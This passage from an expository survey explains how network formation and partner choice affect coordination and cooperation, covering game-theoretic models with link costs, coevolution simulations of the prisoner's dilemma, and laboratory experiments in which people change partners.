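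When the agents choose their links and a link costs κ < 3, two agents who hunt deer by mistake can cut their links with the hare hunters, which earn them nothing, and keep the link with each other. Their group can then grow by one mistake at a time. Starting a move from deer to hare also takes two mistakes, because deer hunters cut their links with agents who hunt hare. The two conventions are equally hard to leave, so the population spends long periods in each, with everyone linked to everyone.

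If κ is between 3 and 4, a link between two hare hunters costs more than it earns, and the only lasting outcome is a complete network in which everyone hunts deer. Above 4 nobody links at all. A higher link cost can therefore make a population better off, by making the poorer convention not worth a link. (With five agents or fewer the results differ somewhat, because a single mistake is then enough to turn everyone to hare.)

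Agents who choose their own partners can end up with the worse convention. Suppose matching on one action earns 3, matching on the other earns 1, and failing to match earns nothing. On a fixed complete network, agents settle on the action worth 3 in the long run. When six or more agents choose their own links and the link cost κ is below 1, the action worth 1 can also last, because its followers link only to one another while their group grows.

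A limit on the number of links changes the shape of the network more than it changes behaviour. Watts and Jackson let each agent hold at most two links. When only one convention is worth the link cost, five agents may form a ring of five, a ring of four with one agent left out, or a triangle and a pair, and mistakes move the group between these networks. If the number of agents is divisible by three, only triangles last. When one member of a triangle makes a mistake, the other two may cut their links to it, but all the other agents already have two links, so the two link to it again once it has corrected its mistake.

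### Laboratory tests

Callander and Plott (2002), in *Principles of Network Development and Evolution*, tested one-sided links with twelve groups of six students at the California Institute of Technology. Each student held information worth 25 cents to anyone who received it, and a link cost 15 cents. If the links formed a ring, each student earned 135 cents a round. In five groups, students chose their links simultaneously and could communicate only through their choices. In the other seven, they could revise their links on a computer for two minutes, at 5 cents a change.

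Callander and Plott counted a network as settled if it stayed the same for three rounds. Two of the five groups in one set and six of the seven in the other settled, all on equilibrium networks. Six of these eight networks were rings that followed the seating order, which was an obvious way for the students to coordinate. When Callander and Plott then raised the cost of links between neighbours, three groups left their ring and settled on a different one.

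Bala and Goyal had assumed that people choose whatever links are best against the current network, but Callander and Plott rejected that hypothesis for their students. Of the thirty students who chose simultaneously, seventeen were better described by a different rule, which was to take one link, to the neighbour on a particular side, and wait for the others to complete the ring. Five chose, in every round, the link needed for one of the two rings in seating order, even though a ring seldom formed. In the groups that failed to settle, at least four of the six students were following the rule and the rest never joined them. The equilibrium was a good guide to where groups ended up, but reaching it seems to have depended on students who gave up money early on to show the others what to do.

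Testing pairwise stability more closely requires links that both sides accept. In *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, Carrillo and Gaduh (2012) had 96 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play 128 matches in groups of six. In each turn, a computer paired the students up, and each pair could form a link or cut an existing one. Everyone in a component received the same benefit, which rose with the component's size, and paid 15 for each of their own links. Carrillo and Gaduh varied the benefits to change which networks were stable, while a single component of all six was always efficient.

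In one version, each member of a component of two received 29, so a student in a pair earned 14 after the cost of one link. A student who linked their pair to another would have held two links and earned at most 13, so the network of three pairs was stable. Some other benefit levels made two groups of three stable, and others made both the empty network and a group of five with one student left out stable.

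No network was stable when students received benefits of 20, 30 and 39 in components of two, three and four. Students in pairs earned 5 each, and two from different pairs could each raise this to 9 by linking, which made a line of four. Either of them could then earn 15 by dropping their old partner. This left a line of three whose middle student earned nothing and could do better by dropping a link to return to a pair.

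The groups tended to settle on the pairwise stable network when there was one and to keep changing links when there was none. When both the empty network and groups of five were stable, students often reached the higher-paying group of five. A first link earned 10 and cost 15, so they had to accept early losses to get there, which means they were looking further ahead than pairwise stability assumes. They also tended to hold too many links, apparently because they could always cut one later without anyone's consent. About a quarter of the students played poorly throughout.

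Pairs also prevailed in an experiment in which links were free. In *Experiments with Network Formation*, Corbae and Duffy (2007) put 96 University of Pittsburgh students into groups of four. A link formed if both students proposed it. The students then played five rounds of a stag hunt, in which the risky action earned 60 cents if a partner also chose it and nothing otherwise, while the safe action earned 35 cents. Students earned their average payoff across partners, not the total. In every game, the computer forced one randomly chosen student to play safe.

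A player in a pair has a one-in-four chance of having the unlucky student as a partner, and can switch to the safe action after one bad round. In the complete network, the other three players always have that student as a partner. Expected earnings over five rounds are about 229 cents in pairs and 194 in the complete network. Pairs are also the only arrangement covering all four players in which each would definitely lose by changing their own proposals.

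Corbae and Duffy imposed a network for the first game and then let the groups choose. Groups that started in pairs formed pairs again 77 percent of the time. Groups that started in a ring or a complete network went back to it less than 3 percent of the time and formed pairs in 25 to 30 percent of games. The drawback of another partner was the risk that partner brought, so the result supports the general idea that people weigh up links but doesn't test what happens as κ rises. Students in these three experiments could not defect on one partner and be dropped for it, whereas players could in the cooperation experiments from 2011 onwards.

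### Lasting pairs and the agents left over

*The formation of partnerships in social networks* (Bloch, Dutta and colleagues, 2016) studies a game closer to the donation game. Agents start with a network and can only lose links. In each period, one random agent needs a favour, which costs c to grant and is worth b to receive. The agent asks its neighbours one after another. If a neighbour agrees, the two form a permanent pair, leave the network and grant each other favours from then on. A neighbour who refuses loses its link to the agent, so an agent whose neighbours all refuse ends up alone.

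Other agents don't punish a refusal, so an agent agrees to a request only if refusing might leave it without a partner. On a line of three, the middle agent refuses the first request it gets from an end, because refusing saves c and the other end will still be available. An end agent agrees because it has no other possible partner. The middle agent always ends up paired with one end, and the other end is isolated.

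On a line of four agents, 1–2–3–4, agents 2 and 3 never pair up. If 2 asks 3 for a favour, 3 refuses, knowing that 4 has no other neighbour and will agree later. The line breaks into the pairs 1–2 and 3–4. Bloch and colleagues proved that sufficiently patient agents form the largest possible number of pairs on any starting network. This result depends on the cost of the first favour, which gives agents a reason to wait. If both partners gained at once, they would rush to pair up, and 2 and 3 might leave 1 and 4 without partners.

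In a laboratory version with five starting networks, students made the equilibrium choice more than 75 percent of the time, and about 78 percent of rounds ended with the largest possible number of pairs. Most mistakes came from accepting requests that students should have refused. More risk-averse students accepted more often, apparently because they feared ending up alone. Students were much better at refusing when they had a neighbour with no other links, like agent 4 in the line.

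### Small changes in cost, large changes in the network

In the connections model, the stable network for five agents goes from densely linked to empty as κ crosses a few thresholds. Later research has shown that large networks can change just as abruptly. *Strategic Random Networks* addresses why a technology that was only an incremental advance in electronic communication seemed to change social life a great deal. It proposes that a small drop in the cost of direct or indirect links can make the equilibrium network very different.

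*The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (Betancourt, 2025) generalizes this result. Agents meet at random and decide, with some randomness, whether to form or cut one-sided links. They care about patterns of links, such as two agents who have each linked to the other, and every agent who formed a link in a given pattern values that pattern equally. As the number of agents grows, the long-run network comes to resemble one in which each link exists with the same fixed probability. That probability balances the agents' payoffs against the number of possible networks of each density. A slight change in the value of a pattern can make the probability jump from high to low.

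Betancourt's example is trade between firms. A firm pays to offer to trade with another, and pays more if the other is further away, but it gains only if the other firm makes an offer too. Each offer is therefore worth more when other firms are making offers. If a tax on the gains from trade rises gradually, the trading network may change little for a while and then break up. Betancourt contrasts this model, in which agents choose only their links, with research such as Sadler and Golub's from 2021, in which agents choose other actions as well.

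## Strategies and links that change together, 2000 to 2009

Agents in Watts and Jackson's model changed both their links and their actions, but they played coordination games, in which an agent does best by acting as its partners do. From 2000 onwards, philosophers, physicists, biologists and sociologists built models in which agents change both their behaviour and their links during the same run, and in most of these models they play a prisoner's dilemma on every link. The agents repeat actions that have brought them high payoffs, or copy neighbours with higher payoffs, rather than looking for an equilibrium. The level of cooperation often depends on whether links or behaviour change faster.

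### Habits of visiting

*A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (Skyrms and Pemantle, 2000) presents the first of these models, in which a link is a habit that can be strong or weak.

1. Every agent keeps a weight for every other agent. All weights start at 1.
2. In each round, every agent visits one other agent. The chance of visiting a particular agent is the weight for that agent divided by the sum of all the visitor's weights.
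3. The visitor and the host play a game.
4. Each adds its payoff to its weight for the other.

Suppose there are ten agents and every visit earns both the visitor and the host 1. In the first round, A has a one-in-nine chance of visiting B. If A does so, and nobody visits A, A's weight for B rises from 1 to 2, out of a total of 10. A now has a 20 percent chance of visiting B again and a 10 percent chance of visiting each of the others, so early chance visits make repeat visits more likely. When only the visitor gains, the chances settle at values that differ from run to run, and no pattern is more likely than any other. If visits are unpleasant and each one makes a repeat less likely, the agents end up visiting everyone equally often.

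Skyrms and Pemantle also let agents forget. If each agent multiplies its old weights by 0.9 before adding a new payoff, a group of ten nearly always breaks up into pairs who visit only each other. Occasionally a star remains, whose outer members visit only the centre. If agents also make occasional random visits, the stars disappear in the long run, except for one group of three when the number of agents is odd. Pairs form here because agents forget everyone they haven't visited lately, even though links are free and all partners are equally good. In the economists' models, pairs formed because further links cost too much or brought too much risk.

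Skyrms and Pemantle then had agents play the stag hunt from the opening section, with every payoff divided by four. As long as nobody changes behaviour, deer hunters end up visiting only deer hunters, because visiting a hare hunter earns them nothing and so adds nothing to their weight for it. A hare hunter earns 0.75 wherever it goes, but hare hunters also end up visiting only each other. Deer hunters stop visiting them, while other hare hunters keep visiting, and each of those visits adds to the host's weight for the visitor.

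The outcome changed when a hunter had a small chance in each round of switching to whichever behaviour had earned more in the round before. When that chance was 10 percent, everyone ended up hunting deer in 22 percent of runs and hare in the rest. When it was 1 percent, everyone ended up hunting deer in 71 percent of runs, because slower switching gives deer hunters time to find one another before they switch to hare. Skyrms and Pemantle also slowed down the network by starting all weights at 1,000, so that a single payoff hardly changed them. Everyone then ended up hunting deer in fewer than 1 percent of runs at either switching rate.

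### Cooperative leaders

In *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel simulate 10,000 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma on a changing network. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0.1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T, which is between 1 and 2, and the cooperator earns nothing. The agents start on a random network with an average of four or eight links per agent, and 60 percent of them cooperate at first. Each round has three steps.

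1. Each agent plays with all its neighbours, using the same action towards each, and adds up its payoffs.
2. Each agent copies the action of its highest-earning neighbour, unless it earns at least as much itself. An agent with a higher-earning neighbour is "unsatisfied".
3. Each unsatisfied defector drops each of its links to other defectors with probability p, and replaces it with a link to an agent drawn at random from the whole population.

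Only defectors search for partners, and they do it to find someone to exploit. A cooperator never drops anybody, so the rule is almost the reverse of out-for-tat. Even so, cooperation was far more common than on a fixed network. With an average of eight links and p = 1, the results were:

| Temptation T | Cooperators, fixed network | Cooperators, changing links | Links of the best-connected cooperator |
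|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 90% | 99% | 25.8 |
| 1.35 | 58% | 99% | 40.5 |
| 1.55 | 38% | 99% | 54.1 |
| 1.75 | 3% | 98% | 56.9 |
| 1.95 | 1% | 96% | 72.1 |

Zimmermann and colleagues call the best-connected cooperator the leader. Suppose T is 1.75 and a defector earns 7.4 from four cooperating and four defecting neighbours. If it replaces one of the defecting neighbours with the leader, which has 30 cooperating partners, its payoff rises to 9.05. But the leader earns 30, so the defector copies it and starts to cooperate. The leader now has 31 cooperating partners and earns 31, so the next defector that links to it in search of someone to exploit is even more likely to start cooperating.

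Some defectors survive. When the network stops changing, no two defectors are linked, and defectors earn more on average than cooperators. Nobody copies them, because every cooperator they exploit has a cooperating neighbour who earns even more. The chains of imitation among cooperators lead up to the leaders, a few very well-connected agents, so the arrangement depends on them.

Cooperation breaks down when a richer defector links to the leader. The leader copies the defector and then exploits all its partners, which makes it the richest agent any of them can see. They copy it, their neighbours copy them, and defection spreads through a large part of the population. This happened mostly when T was high and links changed slowly, with p around 0.05 or less, because leaders then gained links too slowly to stay ahead of the richest defectors. With p near 1, the leader was generally the richest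 agent.

Zimmermann and colleagues made the leader of a settled network defect. The share of cooperators swung sharply before returning to a high level. Making an ordinary agent defect usually caused only a brief disturbance. Cooperation usually recovered after a collapse, but in some runs everyone ended up defecting, and this became more likely when agents changed their behaviour at random more often. Cooperation also requires plenty of cooperators at the start.

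### The speed ratio

In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) gave cooperators and defectors the same ability to change partners. An agent is satisfied with a link if the partner cooperates and dissatisfied if the partner defects. For a link between A and B, either both agents are satisfied, only one is, or neither is.

- If both cooperate, the link stays.
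- If A cooperates and B defects, A wants to move its end of the link away from B, and B wants to keep it. With probability p, A wins and links to a randomly chosen neighbour of B instead. Otherwise nothing changes.
- If both defect, both want to move. With probability p, A keeps the link and points it at a random neighbour of B. Otherwise B keeps it and points it at a random neighbour of A.

The probability p depends on the two agents' total payoffs, Π:

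p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Π_A − Π_B)))

Santos and colleagues set β, which controls how much the difference in payoffs matters, to 0.005. If b = 2 and c = 1, and A and B each have 30 links, half of them to cooperators, then A earns 15 × 1 − 15 × 1 = 0 and B earns 15 × 2 = 30. This makes p 0.46, so B, the richer defector, has only a slight advantage in the dispute.

It makes sense for an agent leaving B to choose one of B's neighbours as its new partner, because B has been trying to link to cooperators. The rule also needs very little information, since an agent only has to know how its current partners behave.

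Agents change both their strategies and their links. Santos and colleagues define the speed ratio W as the typical time between strategy changes divided by the typical time between link changes. At W = 0 the network is fixed, and at W = 4 links change four times as fast as strategies.

With 1,000 agents, an average of 30 links each, b = 2 and c = 1, cooperators died out when W was small and eliminated the defectors when W was above a critical value of about 4. Earlier researchers had found that on a fixed network, if payoffs affect imitation only weakly, cooperation is favoured when b/c is greater than the average number of links. With 30 links, the benefit would have to be more than 30 times the cost. Santos and colleagues chose 30 links partly because real networks can be that dense. In one well-known data set, film actors have an average of about 30 co-stars.

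The critical W rises with the number of links, since a cooperator surrounded by defectors has more of them to replace. Links are also most unequally distributed near the critical value. The few cooperators who survive there attract many links and become hubs, much like the leaders in Zimmermann and colleagues' model. When W is higher, more cooperators compete for the links, so the differences shrink.

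Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, replaced the sharp distinction between good and bad partners with a degree of trust. Each agent gives each partner a score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and adjusts it according to the payoffs the agent gets from that partner. Any link can break, but links involving a defector are much more likely to. On its turn, an agent reconsiders a link with probability q and its strategy otherwise, so q serves as the speed ratio. Cooperation could still become established in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and agents with the same strategy formed stable, densely linked clusters.

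### How fast links change the game

Simulations can locate a threshold but don't explain it. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak analytically solved a case in which links change much faster than strategies.

Take all the pairs made up of one agent of type i and one of type j, where a type is either cooperator or defector. Unlinked pairs form a link at the rate α_i α_j, where α_i measures how eagerly type i looks for new partners. Linked pairs separate at the rate γ_ij. Let φ_ij be the share of these pairs that have a link at a given time. The share stops changing when as many links form as break:

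α_i α_j (1 − φ_ij) = γ_ij φ_ij

which gives

φ_ij = α_i α_j / (α_i α_j + γ_ij).

For example, suppose that any two unlinked agents take a day to link on average. If a link between two cooperators lasts four days on average, they are linked for four days out of five, and φ is 0.8. If links between all other pairs last 16 hours on average, those pairs are linked for 16 hours out of every 40, and φ is 0.4.

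Because links change so quickly, each pair links and separates many times before either agent changes its strategy. An agent's average payoff from another agent is therefore the payoff of the game multiplied by φ, the share of time the two spend linked. Strategies spread as they would if all agents were permanently linked to each other and played a game with these average payoffs.

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector earns 5 from a cooperator, who gets 0. With the link frequencies above, the effective payoffs are:

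| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 0 × 0.4 = 0 |
| Defect | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

In the original game, defecting was better against either kind of partner. In the effective game, cooperating is better against a cooperator, because a defector earns more per meeting but spends only half as much time linked to cooperators as a cooperator does. Defecting is still better against a defector, so the effective game is a coordination game like the stag hunt.

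If x is the share of cooperators in a large population, a cooperator earns 2.4x and a defector earns 2.0x + 0.4(1 − x). These payoffs are equal when x is one half. At 60 percent cooperators, a cooperator earns 1.44 and a defector 1.36, so cooperation spreads until everyone cooperates. At 40 percent, a cooperator earns 0.96 and a defector 1.04, and cooperation dies out.

How long links between defectors last also matters. If two defectors stayed together as long as two cooperators do, φ would be 0.8 for them as well, their effective payoff would be 0.8, and cooperators would need a two-thirds majority. Defectors who drop one another therefore make it easier for cooperation to spread, as they did in Zimmermann and colleagues' model.

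In the donation game, two defectors earn nothing from each other, so only the link frequencies φ for pairs of cooperators and mixed pairs matter. Cooperation can persist if (b − c) × φ for two cooperators is greater than b × φ for a mixed pair. Pacheco and colleagues write this as r > c/b, where r is the proportion by which mixed pairs are linked less often than pairs of cooperators. In the example, r is 0.5. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which describes when evolution favours helping a relative, with r in place of the degree of relatedness. The share of cooperators needed at the start is (1 − r)c / (r(b − c)), which for b = 3 and c = 1 is again one half.

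The condition depends strongly on how long links last compared with how long they take to form. Suppose a mixed link lasts half as long as a link between cooperators, and a link between defectors breaks at once. Pacheco and colleagues suggest these lifetimes because they are proportional to the partners' average payoff. If a link between cooperators lasts θ times as long as a link takes to form, the condition becomes b/c > 2 + θ. The benefit then has to be more than three times the cost when θ = 1, and more than six times when θ = 4. When agents find each other again quickly, a cooperator who leaves a defector is soon linked to it again, so leaving achieves little.

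The same rescaling can remove a milder dilemma. In the snowdrift game from the opening section, everyone ends up shovelling if r is greater than 1/6.

Pacheco and colleagues checked the formula by simulating 100 agents, half of them cooperators at first, in a game whose tipping point was about 35 percent cooperators. When links changed fast enough, cooperation took over almost every time, as predicted. The formula was also accurate well outside the extreme case for which they derived it, and the outcome shifted from one limit to the other over roughly a tenfold range of the speed ratio. (The paper's text and figure caption disagree about which side of equal speeds this range falls on.) A lone cooperator among defectors still does worse than they do, so fast links protect cooperation that is already common but cannot start it.

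### Friends of friends

People often meet new partners through old ones. Sociologists had mostly expected this to help cooperation, because it creates close-knit groups whose members know about each other's behaviour. Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues (2007), in *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks*, found that it reduced cooperation.

The agents in this model start with no links. Either partner can end a link, but both must agree to form one, and each compares what the link would earn with what it would cost. Holding k links costs κk^a, with a between 1 and 2. When a is above 1, each additional link costs more than the last. If the total cost is 0.05k², the first link costs 0.05, the second 0.15, the tenth 0.95 and the eleventh 1.05. Two cooperators earn 1 each from a link, so a cooperator stops at ten partners. Two defectors earn only 0.1 each, so a defector keeps at most one link to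 another defector. When agents change strategy, they copy the highest earner among themselves and their partners.

An agent looking for a new partner turns either to a partner of one of its partners or to a stranger. In the first case, the two agents each learn what the other did last. With a stranger, the agent has to rely on its general level of trust, which it learns from experience.

Hanaki and colleagues ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of settings and 1,000 agents each. On average, 37 percent of agents cooperated when each link took a large amount from an agent's payoff, and 19 percent when it took a small amount. Small deductions let some cooperators collect a great many partners. If one of them then defected by mistake, it earned so much that its partners tended to copy it before they had all cut their links, and cooperation crashed repeatedly. Large deductions kept the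 damage small. They can also make agents poorer, since a population with more cooperators may still earn less after the deductions.

In runs with expensive links, cooperation was about 11 percentage points lower when agents always sought links with friends of friends than when they never did. Hanaki and colleagues attribute about three fifths of this drop to the triangles these links create and the rest to the information the links bring.

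This example shows why triangles harm cooperation. Suppose T is 1.4 and the cost of k links is 0.05k². A is a cooperator with three cooperating partners, and a defector, B, links to A. A earns 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and B earns 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35. A is B's only partner and earns more, so B copies A and cooperates. But if B also links to A's three partners, B earns 5.6 − 0.8 = 4.8, which is more than any of them earns, so they copy B.

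Information does harm for a related reason. Cooperators refuse links with players they know have defected, so those defectors never have a successful cooperator to copy. Hanaki and colleagues describe a trade-off between reinforcement, in which cooperators keep to themselves, and expansion, in which they expose themselves to defectors and convert some of them. Ending links unilaterally already provides a good deal of reinforcement, and more information adds to it at the expense of expansion.

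Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008) reached a different conclusion about information in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*. Their agents drop the partner with the worst reputation and look for a replacement with a good reputation among their partners' partners. This search helped cooperation more than random replacement did.

The two results are compatible if the rules for forming links account for the difference. In Hanaki and colleagues' model, a well-informed cooperator can turn a defector away. In Santos and colleagues' model, the chosen partner has no say, so a defector can still attach itself to a successful cooperator and copy it, and expansion continues however much agents know. This model also links agents to a partner's partner, but it avoids the drawback of triangles because the agent cuts its link to the defector when it links to the defector's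 neighbour.

### Imitation, fixed numbers of links and free moves

Most of these results depend on agents copying richer neighbours. In the example with the leader, the defector who converted was earning 9.05, and would earn 5 by cooperating if nothing else changed. The leader's income came from its 30 cooperating partners, which the defector didn't acquire by copying its behaviour. An agent that chose whichever action earned it more with its current links would always defect. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, concludes that imitation supports cooperation on networks better than rules by which agents choose the best reply to their neighbours' current behaviour. It also concludes that networks have no general tendency to help or hinder cooperation, and that their effect depends on how agents change their strategies. Later researchers have replaced imitation with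 agents that learn from their own rewards, and have tested how people choose.

Several models also fix the total number of links. In the models of Zimmermann and colleagues and of Santos and colleagues, a new link immediately replaces each broken one, so an agent who leaves a bad partner does not end up with fewer partners. This makes leaving more attractive than it would be if the agent might not find a replacement. These models also cannot show whether a population would split into pairs or become more sparsely connected if agents could hold fewer links. The number of links can vary in the models of Hanaki and colleagues and of Pacheco and colleagues, but only Hanaki and colleagues make links reduce an agent's payoff.

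Agents also pay nothing to change partners, apart from the delay. Zimmermann and colleagues interpret a low p as representing high costs of breaking an agreement and finding someone willing to make a new one, but their model doesn't charge agents for either. A later model, in *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, has agents pay for reputation information if they search the whole population for a new partner, but not if they search nearby. Even a paid search may fail and leave the agent with a random partner.

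### When a core of cooperators forms

The effect of the speed ratio on cooperation differed between models. In some, cooperation rose sharply above a threshold, while in others it was highest or lowest at an intermediate ratio, or there was no threshold. Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto (2022), in *Enabling imitation-based cooperation in dynamic social networks*, tried to explain these differences by putting different rules for links and strategies into one mathematical framework.

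In their simplest rule for links, a random pair meets at each step, and one of the two decides. It links to the other if the other cooperates and cuts any existing link if the other defects. After a while, two cooperators are always linked, two defectors never are, and a cooperator and a defector are linked half the time, depending on which of them decided last. This produces a core-periphery network with the cooperators as the core. With 15 cooperators and 5 defectors, each cooperator has links to the other 14 and to an average of 2.5 defectors, while each defector has an average of 7.5 links, all to cooperators. As long as nobody changes strategy, this network forms from any starting network.

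If agents do change strategy, the core and its periphery are temporary. Eventually, either everyone cooperates and is linked to everyone else, or everyone defects and nobody has any links. The outcome depends on how agents imitate. Bara and colleagues simulated 20 agents with b = 100 and c = 50. When agents copied any neighbour who earned more, defection took over on nearly all starting networks unless links changed at least ten times as fast as strategies. When cooperators changed strategy only if most of their neighbours defected, cooperation did well at every speed of link change.

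Pacheco and colleagues' formula helps explain the defeat. Under this rule for links, r is exactly 0.5, and c/b is also 0.5, since b = 100 and c = 50. Cooperators then earn less than defectors at any share below 100 percent, so changing links quickly cannot prevent their defeat. Some cooperators remained above the apparent threshold because the runs ended before many agents had a chance to change strategy. Bara and colleagues conclude that such a threshold disappears if the game goes on for long enough, and that other thresholds in the literature may also result from short runs. This explanation is unlikely to apply to the threshold Santos and colleagues found, since their cooperators eliminated the defectors above it.

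In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) studied the same rule for links in a mean-field model, where the population is infinitely large and only the overall distribution of behaviour matters. Links adjust instantly, and an agent can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. The strength of a link is the average of the two agents' levels of cooperation. Agents move towards their neighbours' levels, and faster towards those of neighbours who earn more.

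Russell and colleagues proved that if a population starts with one group that fully cooperates and another that fully defects, the average level of cooperation never falls when b is at least 3c and the cooperators' initial share is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). For c = 1, this range is 25 to 75 percent when b = 5 and only 50 percent when b = 3. The lower limit equals the tipping point in Pacheco and colleagues' formula when r is 0.5. These conditions are sufficient, so cooperation may also rise outside them.

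The requirement that b be at least 3c comes from the case where all agents have reached nearly the same level. If one agent then raises its level by 1 percent, its links become 0.5 percent stronger. It receives 0.5 percent more help but gives 1.5 percent more, because both its level and the strength of its links have increased. The agent gains only if b is more than 3c.

Without random changes, the population converges on a single level of cooperation, so no lasting core of cooperators surrounded by defectors can form in this model. The final level lies between the highest and lowest starting levels. If half the population cooperates at first and agents ignore payoffs when they imitate, everyone ends up at 0.61, compared with 0.5 on a network where everyone is equally linked, because cooperators have stronger links and so influence others more. If payoffs strongly affect imitation and the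 initial share of cooperators lies strictly within the limits above, the final level is close to 1.

Small random changes in behaviour let agents try levels of cooperation that nobody around them has reached. In simulations with b = 4 and c = 1, the population first gathered around one level and then drifted towards full cooperation, whereas on a network with equal links it drifted towards defection. Russell and colleagues proved that the population has a stable long-run distribution, but their proof requires random changes far larger than those in the simulations. So far, only simulations show that cooperation lasts when the changes are small.

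## Experiments with people who can change partners, from 2011

Most of the models in the last section assume that agents copy neighbours who earn more than they do. The models' main prediction is that cooperation does better when agents can change partners. From 2011, researchers tested this prediction on people playing for small amounts of money.

These experiments had a well-established baseline. In repeated social dilemmas with a set number of rounds, 50 to 60 percent of people typically cooperate at first, and only about 10 percent still do in the last few rounds. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, give the usual explanation. Perhaps half of all people are conditional cooperators, who help as long as others do. When they have to play in a group that includes free riders, they gradually stop helping.

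### Fixed networks

A fixed network could slow this decline if it placed conditional cooperators next to each other. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested this idea with groups of 24 people, whose contributions benefited their neighbours. The five networks ranged from separate, fully linked groups to a random network in which everyone had equally many links. The network had no significant effect on average contributions. Suri and Watts then added artificial players who always contributed either everything or nothing, and found that people generally behaved like conditional cooperators. Cooperative neighbours evidently did not encourage one another enough for the shape of the network to matter.

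Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma gave similar results. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the decisions of 400 people playing on small square grids. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and in ten groups the neighbours changed after every round. They note that people in such experiments cooperate much less than the models predict. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, also in 2012, reported that cooperation did no better on networks where some players had many more neighbours than others, although such networks had often helped cooperation in models. Players in these experiments responded to how many of their neighbours had cooperated and to their own choice in the previous round. They did not copy whoever earned most, which is how cooperation spreads from the leaders in Zimmermann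 and colleagues' model.

Fixed networks can sustain cooperation when b/c is larger than the number of neighbours, the strict condition from the last section. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) tested this on people. With b = 3 and c = 1, the condition allows each player at most two neighbours.

### The first experiments with changing links

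*Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni, 2010) combined a laboratory experiment with a simulation. In the experiment, 108 Italian students played ten rounds of an investment game in groups of 18, with a new partner each round. One player sent some of 10 tokens to the other, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the receiver decided how much to return. Boero and colleagues estimated how each student responded to good and bad treatment, then programmed simulated agents to respond the same way. Different fixed networks produced much the same results as random ones. Cooperation rose substantially only when agents could break links with free riders.

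In *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011) let the players themselves break links. Groups of ten students at the University of Göttingen played 30 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Each student had three partners at a time and chose separately whether to cooperate with each. Two cooperators earned €0.25 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When only one of the two cooperated, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator lost €0.10. In ten groups the partners were fixed. In the other ten, students could end a relationship after a round, and the computer then assigned them a new partner at random.

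Cooperation was significantly higher in the groups that could change partners. Students tended to cut links with defectors, while pairs of cooperators stayed together for a long time. The networks became much more clustered than random cutting would have made them, and the most cooperative students were the most clustered, although nobody could see the network. In Hanaki and colleagues' model, clustering harmed cooperation because a defector linked to all the members of a cluster could outearn them and be copied. Clustering doesn't carry this risk when people don't copy high earners.

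In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) made cooperation harder by having each person choose the same action towards all their neighbours. Cooperation declined when the computer shuffled the network randomly every round, when the network was fixed, and when people could change links only occasionally. In the fourth condition, people could change links often, and cooperation stayed high. They mostly broke links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators.

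### How fast links have to change

The two experiments of 2011 gave seemingly different results on how quickly people must be able to change partners for cooperation to rise. In Fehl and colleagues' experiment, students could change one partner a round, and cooperation rose. According to Wang and colleagues, Rand and colleagues found no significant increase at about that rate, and some readers took this as evidence for a threshold like the critical speed ratio in Santos and colleagues' model. Wang and colleagues thought the evidence too limited to settle the question, because one experiment had tried a single rate and the other only two, and the effects were small. The experiments also differed in whether people could treat each partner separately.

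They therefore tested a much wider range. Groups of 24 people, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, played 12 rounds. Each player started with five partners and chose one action for all of them. The payoffs per partner were:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | −1 |
| Defect | 7 | 1 |

After every round, every third round or every sixth round, players could make one, three or five changes to their links. Each change was either cutting a link, which needed nobody's consent, or proposing one, which the other player could refuse. A refused proposal still counted as a change. Players could see up to five past actions of everyone in the group, so they could identify cooperators they had never played with. In both 2011 experiments, chance decided whom a player could link to, and players could not refuse a link.

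When people could change links every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 percent for most of the game, while it declined on fixed networks. One change every third round, or three in the whole game, was enough to increase cooperation significantly. Further changes helped less and less, and there was no sign of a threshold. A single opportunity to change links, halfway through the game, had little or no effect.

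Wang and colleagues drew the players for all 94 of their games from the same 108 people, who averaged about 21 games each and so were unusually experienced. They randomised the order of the conditions and adjusted the estimates for experience, but people new to the game might still behave differently.

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, found that links can also change too fast. They placed 1,529 people, who each played only once, in 90 groups averaging 17 members. Each player paid 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100 units, or paid nothing and gave nothing. The game lasted 15 rounds, but the players didn't know this. After each round, the computer randomly picked a fixed percentage of all pairs, called the rewiring rate. In each pair, one randomly chosen player decided alone whether to form or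 cut the link, knowing what the other had just done. The researchers tried nine rewiring rates from 0 to 100 percent, with ten groups at each.

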